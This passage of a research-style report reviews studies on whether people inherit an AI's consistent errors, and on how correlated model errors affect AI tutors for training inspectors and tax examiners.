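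The experiment had four participants, no comparison group, and no later test of whether the improvement lasted. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Still, the experiment suggests that a person can learn something from a model that nobody has put into words, if someone chooses the right examples. A tax agency could apply the same method to the model that ranks its returns by looking for patterns behind the rankings and showing examiners returns that illustrate them.

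Two differences would make this harder in a tax office. AlphaZero plays far better than any human, so its preferred move is a good stand-in for the right answer. A model that ranks tax returns has no such record, so the agency would have to check each pattern against closed audits before teaching it. The students were also among the best players alive and could work out the purpose of a line of moves, whereas a recruit might learn nothing from comparing two returns.

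### Laboratory work with a chatbot

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted a series of practical tasks in a biology laboratory.

Of the participants with language models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial can't exclude a modest benefit, and the models date from mid-2025, so newer ones might help more. But most participants with access to a model that could answer almost any factual question still could not complete the tasks. Food and building inspectors learn partly by touching, smelling and measuring things, and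 would probably have the same difficulty with that part of their job.

### Language models as interviewers

Software companies now sell language models that interview departing staff, transcribe the answers and draft a manual. Models can conduct interviews in bulk. Late in 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its models had interviewed 1,250 professionals, although about their use of AI and not their expertise. The companies claim that their products preserve know-how, but there seems to be no published trial in which successors learned from a model's interviews with departing staff and then did the job unaided.

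Parts of cognitive task analysis look well suited to a model, because the questions about each decision are nearly the same every time and a model can keep asking them for 20 hours. It is less clear whether a model would detect that an expert had skipped a step, which a human analyst often does by imagining doing the task. Researchers could find out by repeating the surgeons' study with a model as the interviewer and counting how much of the master list it recovered. A model that matched the 66% would make the method affordable for a small inspectorate.

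Sandia's experience suggests caution about what cheaper recording would achieve. By 2015, the laboratory was first ranking the people whose knowledge was critical, then meeting each of them before the interview, and offering both full recordings and clips through a search engine (Miller and Henderson, 2015, in *Knowledge Management*). None of these steps is mainly transcription. Route Fifty's *Kansas City nuclear facility captures expert know-how* (2004) reports that where two or three experts shared a process, each was sometimes unsure what the others did, so the staff who recorded them also had to work out how their parts of the process fitted together.

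Language models should help more with finding relevant records. They transcribe far better than the software Sandia had in 2000, and they can match a question to a passage that uses different words. At Los Alamos, a model with access to the Rocky Flats papers could have compared each proposed experiment with the old reports before anyone spent money on it, without waiting for a former employee to remember. A tax agency could have a model search closed audits for similar cases whenever an examiner opens a new one. This would preserve the office's records better than its skills, because an examiner who is given the matching file has not learned to spot the resemblance.

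Software developers are writing down their know-how because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) work badly without it. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before, and analysed 331 answers. Most described doing familiar work faster or taking on work that had been out of reach. About 12% described new work built around AI, such as setting the standards and context that agents should follow.

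This changes the incentives that Cowan and colleagues described. The benefits of a guide for recruits come slowly, and its author may have left by then. A developer who writes down that every database change must be reversible sees the agent follow the rule the same afternoon. If it misunderstands her, she finds what the instruction left out and adds it. Tax examiners who worked with agents would have the same incentive to explain what they wanted, and the tax agency would collect its experts' standards as a by-product.

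But like MYCIN's rules, instructions for an agent can work without the reasons a learner needs. An agency could ask whoever writes each instruction to add a sentence of explanation while they are still there. Choudhuri and colleagues also warn that some developers may become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. Their survey can't show how common this is, because fewer than one in ten of the invited developers responded, and the researchers relied on self-reports rather than testing anyone's skill.

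### The parts of an examiner's judgement that capture can reach

Structured interviews should recover checks like the bank examiner's on valuations and visit notes, the order in which she makes them, and what would lead her to drop a query. The evidence is strongest for this kind of knowledge, because researchers have counted what experts omit and tested training based on the interviews. This knowledge also covers much of what a recruit needs in his first year.

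She could probably pass on her sense of what an ordinary file looks like more easily through examples than through interviews. The customer-support and chess studies suggest that people can learn such patterns from well-chosen cases and, to some extent, use them without help. In both kinds of work, though, the right answer is known quickly or a far stronger player can supply it. A regulator has such answers only for loans whose outcome it knows.

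No project described here has shown that it preserved experts' judgement of when a standard should change, for example when a tidy file stops being a warning sign. The nuclear laboratories came closest to trying, because their interviewers asked designers to explain old choices as well as list them, but nobody has tested whether watching the interviews helps the next generation make better choices.

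## Whether learners take over the AI's mistakes

An AI tutor that teaches experts' judgement will sometimes be wrong, however the agency has preserved that judgement. The examiner who adopted half of the AI's blind spots was an invented example, but psychologists have measured something close to it. They had people work with an AI that always made the same mistake, and then took the AI away.

### An AI that was always wrong about one kind of picture

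Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, invented a disease and asked people to diagnose it from pictures of tissue. Each picture showed 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the people learned that a patient had the disease if most of the cells were dark, and the other half learned the opposite rule. They all practised until they could apply their rule. One group then judged 60 pictures alone. Another group judged the same pictures with a label above each one, "positive" or "negative", which they believed came from an AI system.

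The researchers had decided the labels in advance. Fifty were right. The other ten, on pictures with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, were always wrong. None of these pictures appeared among the first ten, so people had time to start trusting the labels.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, people who had the labels misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten pictures, and people without them misjudged 0.7. Two more experiments, with about 200 people each, tested what happened after the labels were removed. In the second experiment, everyone finished by judging 25 pictures without labels. In the third, everyone judged 40 pictures with labels and 40 without, but some started with the labels and others without them. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

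| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Labels, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | Labels, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then labels | 7% | 37% |

People in every group judged at least 95% of the other pictures correctly, so carelessness can't explain the difference. Those who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake when they worked alone, and they extended the mistake to new cases. The second experiment included five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. On average, people who had used the AI judged 2.9 of the five in line with the AI's mistake, compared with 2.2 for people who had not.

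Working alone first did not protect people in the third experiment. Those who had judged 40 pictures almost perfectly did as badly as the others when the labels appeared. That is discouraging for the veteran examiner, although judging 40 pictures is very different from examining tax returns for fifteen years. Noticing the errors didn't protect people either, since 81% of participants said they had spotted mistakes in the AI's advice.

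These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of a blind spot people take over:

share taken over = (error rate after AI − error rate without AI) ÷ (1 − error rate without AI)

The result is about 14% for the second experiment and 28% for the third, well below the 50% in the example. With these shares, violations that both the AI and the examiner miss would rise from 10 in 1,000 to between 16 and 21.

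The share for an examiner could be higher or lower. The participants knew a simple rule that gave the right answer, but a recruit learning to judge a restaurant's accounts has no such rule. The participants' errors also increased while they worked with the AI, which suggests that longer use could make the problem worse. On the other hand, they were tested right after the labels disappeared. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned the mistake, or may only have been slow to start looking carefully again. If they were only slow, the effect might disappear within a day, but nobody tested them later.

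People also varied widely around these averages. In the third experiment, the scores were so spread out that some people probably repeated the AI's mistake most of the time and others hardly ever did.

### What a warning can do

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the same task to test a simple remedy. In the first of three experiments, they told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. Once the AI was off, the first group misjudged 7% of the critical pictures, the second 13% and the third 19%. The order suggests that stressing the errors helps, but the differences in this phase could be due to chance.

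For the second experiment, 198 people recruited online read either a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, or a message without it. Those who had read the warning made about half as many errors once the AI was off. The third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that never had the AI:

| Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
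| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, when both groups made about eight times as many errors as people working alone. It seems to have helped afterwards, when people who had read the warning took over about 10% of the blind spot by the formula above, and those who had not took over about 19%. But this benefit is uncertain, because the warned group's 15% was not reliably different from the unwarned group's 24%. Nor was it reliably different from the 6% for people who had never used the AI.

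People who had used the AI in this experiment estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but still followed it on the pictures where it was wrong. With a warning, a recruit knows to be careful but not which returns need the care. An agency should still give one, because it takes only a sentence.

### Learning from answers that come afterwards

A tutor that waits until the learner has committed to an answer may still teach her a bias, as *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed. In the study, 50 people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

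New participants then judged each group of faces, saw the model's answer, and could change their own. Before working with the model, they had chosen "sad" for 50% of the groups. While they worked with it, the share of "sad" among their initial answers, before seeing the model's answer for each group, rose to 56% and reached 61% by the end. Other participants saw answers from people instead of the model, and their judgements didn't shift reliably.

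Participants also changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11% of disagreements with another person. When the researchers told participants that the AI's answers came from a person, the bias still grew, but by less.

The model exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a 3% tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it called every group sad. Examiners' past decisions fall between accurate and random. A tax agency that trained a model on those decisions, taught recruits with the model and then trained the next model on the recruits' decisions might enlarge a small bias each time. Glickman and Sharot tested only one round, from people to model and back to people, so growth over further rounds is a prediction.

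The same process can also make people more accurate. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, again answering before they saw the AI's estimate. An AI that overstated the figure by about 25 points shifted their own estimates up by about two points. An accurate AI reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate AI had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them equally. For an AI tutor, this makes the accuracy of the answers it reveals at least as important as their timing.

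Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce and mixed. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The clinicians seemed to have guessed the model's criteria and adopted them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for a similar change on Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events. He compared forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT came out, and found no clear movement towards the models' errors after allowing for forecasts getting closer to the truth. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the models he tested, so they have more reason than recruits would to trust their own judgement.

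### Accepting less evidence

AI advice can change how people judge without making them less accurate. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each. Some worked alone, and others had help based on GPT-4 output, which the researchers had set to be right 70% of the time. The AI recommended an answer to some of those it helped, with or without an explanation or a way to explore alternatives, and gave the rest only evidence to explore.

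The researchers measured how much evidence people needed before they said yes, using a method called signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of real themes that a person spots, *F* is the share of absent themes that she wrongly reports, and *Z* converts each share into standard deviations, her threshold is:

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Suppose two tax examiners each judge 100 faulty returns and 100 sound ones. The first challenges 70 of the faulty returns and 10 of the sound ones, while the second challenges 80 and 20. Both judge 160 of the 200 returns correctly. But the first has a threshold of 0.38 and the second has a threshold of 0, and the second wrongly challenges twice as many sound returns.

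All the groups in the experiment were about equally accurate. People who received recommendations had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people working alone, while the thresholds of people who only explored evidence did not clearly differ from those of people working alone. The group that only explored evidence improved most between the first and second halves of the experiment at telling real themes from false ones, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who received a bare recommendation.

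People who knew more about this kind of task were better at spotting themes, but their thresholds moved as much as everyone else's. Benk and Miller describe them as experts, though all the participants were members of the public. The lower threshold wasn't obviously harmful here, because people working alone were so reluctant to report a theme that they must have missed many real ones. In an office where colleagues have to apply the same standard, the change in threshold matters even if accuracy stays the same. A test that counted only correct answers wouldn't detect the shift. The experiment had no final phase without AI, so it can't show whether the lower threshold lasts.

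### How often learners catch a tutor's mistakes

All of these experiments used assistants or simple algorithms that gave people answers, but two studies from 2025 came closer to testing a tutor. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 learners could check its answers against an online textbook and search engines, and could earn a small bonus for reporting a mistake with a button under each reply.

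In a study led by Tiffany Li, learners whose chatbot made errors had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. They solved 25% to 30% of the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for people whose chatbot made none. Some learners checked only the answers that conflicted with what they already believed, which is little use to a beginner. People who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors. Li suggests introducing such chatbots after students have learned the basics. An agency could have recruits learn the main rules from a textbook or an instructor before using the AI tutor.

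Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 people learning mathematics to receive no AI feedback, or AI feedback that was wrong none, half or all of the time. Learners clearly improved when the feedback was always right, and also when it was always wrong. People who received only wrong feedback spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion, so Steinbach and colleagues think they noticed the feedback was wrong and thought harder. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no clear gain. A usable tutor would be wrong far less than half the time, so its learners would have even less reason to suspect it.

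According to *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, students should quickly notice an AI tutor's technical slips, such as rejecting "0.30 euros" because the answer key says "30 cents", but they probably won't notice wrong explanations in convincing language.

Designers can make a chatbot's mistakes somewhat easier to catch. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that learners detected faulty reasoning more often when the chatbot gave shorter answers. Fewer learners adopted wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed.

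Neither of the 2025 studies tested whether someone taught by a tutor with a consistent blind spot still has it weeks later, on new cases, which is what an agency most needs to know. A tutor might do less harm than the assistants in the other experiments, because one that asks learners to explain their reasoning gives them more chances to find the flaw themselves. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 adults in which one kind of AI tutor steps in after each error and guides the learner with questions, whereas Vicente and Matute's labels appeared beside every picture from the start.

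But a tutor could also do more harm. People expect a tutor to correct them, so they may take its mistakes as lessons, whereas they can treat an assistant's mistakes as bad advice on a single case. A tutor also explains its reasons, and learners can apply faulty reasons to cases it never mentioned. Students often use a tutor as an assistant, though. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues examined 9,490 chats and found that students often bypassed the chatbot's teaching methods to get what they wanted. The assistant experiments apply fairly directly to a recruit who does this.

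AI tutors can also be very accurate on familiar material. No More Marking, an education company, describes a school tutoring study in which the AI made errors in 0.14% of its messages. But school subjects usually have settled answers, unlike unaudited tax returns.

### A tutor built on a different model

An agency could limit the harm by using a tutor whose mistakes differ from those of the AI its examiners will check. The obvious way is to buy the tutor from a different company. It would then matter less if recruits picked up some of the tutor's mistakes.

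Different AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Coming from the same company raised this rate by only 2 percentage points in that set and 7 in a larger one. Similar training data may partly explain the shared errors.

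More recent measurements support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Combining 15 models by majority vote gave 84% accuracy, below the 91% of the best single model. Spiro compared forecasts from GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. He puts the usual figure between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

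If the tutor and the AI under examination each miss 5% of violations, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the tutor would miss about seven in ten of the violations that the AI missed. A human teacher with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.3 would miss about a third of them. Buying the tutor from another company requires a second contract and a second security review. It protects the agency if one supplier raises its prices or withdraws, and it removes a direct conflict of interest, but it does much less to reduce shared errors.

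The tutor could also run on an older or openly published model on the office's own computers. According to Kim and colleagues, more accurate models resemble each other more. They estimate that, among the 71 models, two that are well above average in accuracy choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong, compared with about 58% for one well above average and one well below. By this measure, choosing a weaker model makes a much larger difference than choosing one from another company.

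The measure suits multiple-choice questions better than oversight. Two models that pick different wrong options have made different mistakes. But an examiner either opens a tax return or leaves it, so an older model that leaves a fraudulent return makes the same mistake as a newer one that leaves it, whatever its reasoning. The older model will probably also miss frauds that the newer one catches, and teach those mistakes too. Control is a stronger reason for an office to run its own model. Nobody else can withdraw or alter it, so the office can test it once and know what its recruits are learning from. The office would need computers and technical staff, and would have to accept a tutor that explains things less well. Nobody seems to have tested how independent its learners would be.

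An agency could also run several models on its old returns and save the returns they disagree about for recruits to discuss with an instructor. In the Colombian benchmark, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, though a vote often failed to identify which one.

### Cases with known outcomes

Instead of choosing a tutor with different mistakes, an agency could take the verdicts from a library of closed cases and use the model only to hold the conversation, ask questions and give hints. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with the accurate algorithm supports this, because people's own judgement improved when the answer they saw afterwards was true. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, by contrast, nobody told people after each picture whether they had been right.

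The library is independent of the AI only if the outcomes it records are. If the AI chose which returns to audit, recruits could learn to miss what it misses, even from accurate records. The safest material comes from before the AI arrived, from random audits, or from cases settled by something other than an examiner's opinion, such as a court ruling or a taxpayer's confession. Random audits are expensive because most of them find little, but the returns they catch that the AI wrongly passed are the most useful ones to teach with.

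The model could still mislead recruits when it explains why a verdict was right. An agency could reduce this risk by attaching the original examiner's reasons to each case, if she recorded them, and having the tutor quote them.

### Planted errors

A tutor could also make deliberate mistakes for recruits to find. This would teach them to check, and show their manager which of them don't check. The 15% in Li and colleagues' first study suggests that most recruits would do badly at first, and that a small bonus wouldn't fix that. Steinbach and colleagues found that learners who already knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback, so the exercise should work better later in a course.

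In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People who had to correct any errors they flagged made less effort and accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to flag them. Payment for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who had said in a survey a week earlier that they were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A tutor should therefore let recruits flag a suspect answer with one click and leave the correction until later.

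Planted errors take little work once an agency has a library of cases, but a recruit who misses one learns something false, so the tutor has to disclose them all before the session ends. Planted errors can only represent mistakes that somebody already knows about. Practice at finding them may make a recruit more suspicious in general, but it can't show him a blind spot that the designers share with the AI. No trial seems to have measured whether people taught this way are more independent afterwards.

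### Examiners who set the final test

Even if the tutor is imperfect, the agency can find out what recruits learned, but it should have people, not another AI, set and mark the final test. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. As a result, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

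Human examiners are not wholly independent either. Spiro found that before ChatGPT came out, forecasters' errors already followed a pattern across subjects much like the models', which suggests that the models learned some of the bias from people. But the comparison covered only five subjects, and individual people's errors overlap with each other, and with AI's, much less than models' errors overlap with each other.

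Setting a test takes far less of an expert's time than teaching a course. A few days a year might be enough to choose the cases, check that the outcomes are sound and mark the reasoning. Finding enough violations that the AI missed would still take more work. The examiners should also record how often each recruit challenges sound returns as well as faulty ones, which would show any change in threshold like the one Benk and Miller found.

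The evidence for having humans set the test is mostly indirect. An outside evaluator's results showed that the Navy's tutor was weak in security training. No study has compared recruits who expected a test set by humans with recruits who expected one set by the tutor.

### An office with no experts left

Some of these safeguards stop working once the experts are gone. An office that has lost all its examiners can still buy a tutor from another company or run an older model, since neither requires knowledge of the work. But when the two models disagree about a return, nobody in the office can tell which is right.

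Cases with known outcomes are more reliable for training, provided that the outcome didn't depend on the missing experts. Examples include a court ruling, a bank failure, or an outbreak of food poisoning that doctors traced to a kitchen that had passed its inspection. A beginner can learn from such cases without a veteran to vouch for them. But they mostly concern failures serious enough for outsiders to notice, so they aren't a representative sample, and they become less useful as laws and methods change. The office can't easily add to them with random audits, because it has nobody competent to do them.

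The office could also plant simple errors in these cases. If a court found that a business had hidden its cash sales, the tutor can claim that the records were complete and see whether the recruit objects. To plant subtler errors, such as calling slightly odd accounts normal, the office needs someone who can confirm that the accounts are odd.

The office could adapt Vicente and Matute's use of pictures with no right answer into a check that needs no expert. Before the course, it could collect returns on which several models disagree and have recruits judge them, then give them a similar set afterwards. If recruits agree with the tutor's model much more often after the course, they may be absorbing its leanings. The model may be right about some of the returns, so this wouldn't prove the recruits wrong, but it would be a reason to look for outside help.

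That help would have to come from examiners elsewhere. A bank regulator that can't borrow two examiners from a neighbouring state for a year may still be able to borrow them for a week to choose and mark a final test. The borrowed examiners would need to be people the same AI hasn't taught. If every state bought the same tutor in the same year, there might soon be no suitable examiners left to borrow.
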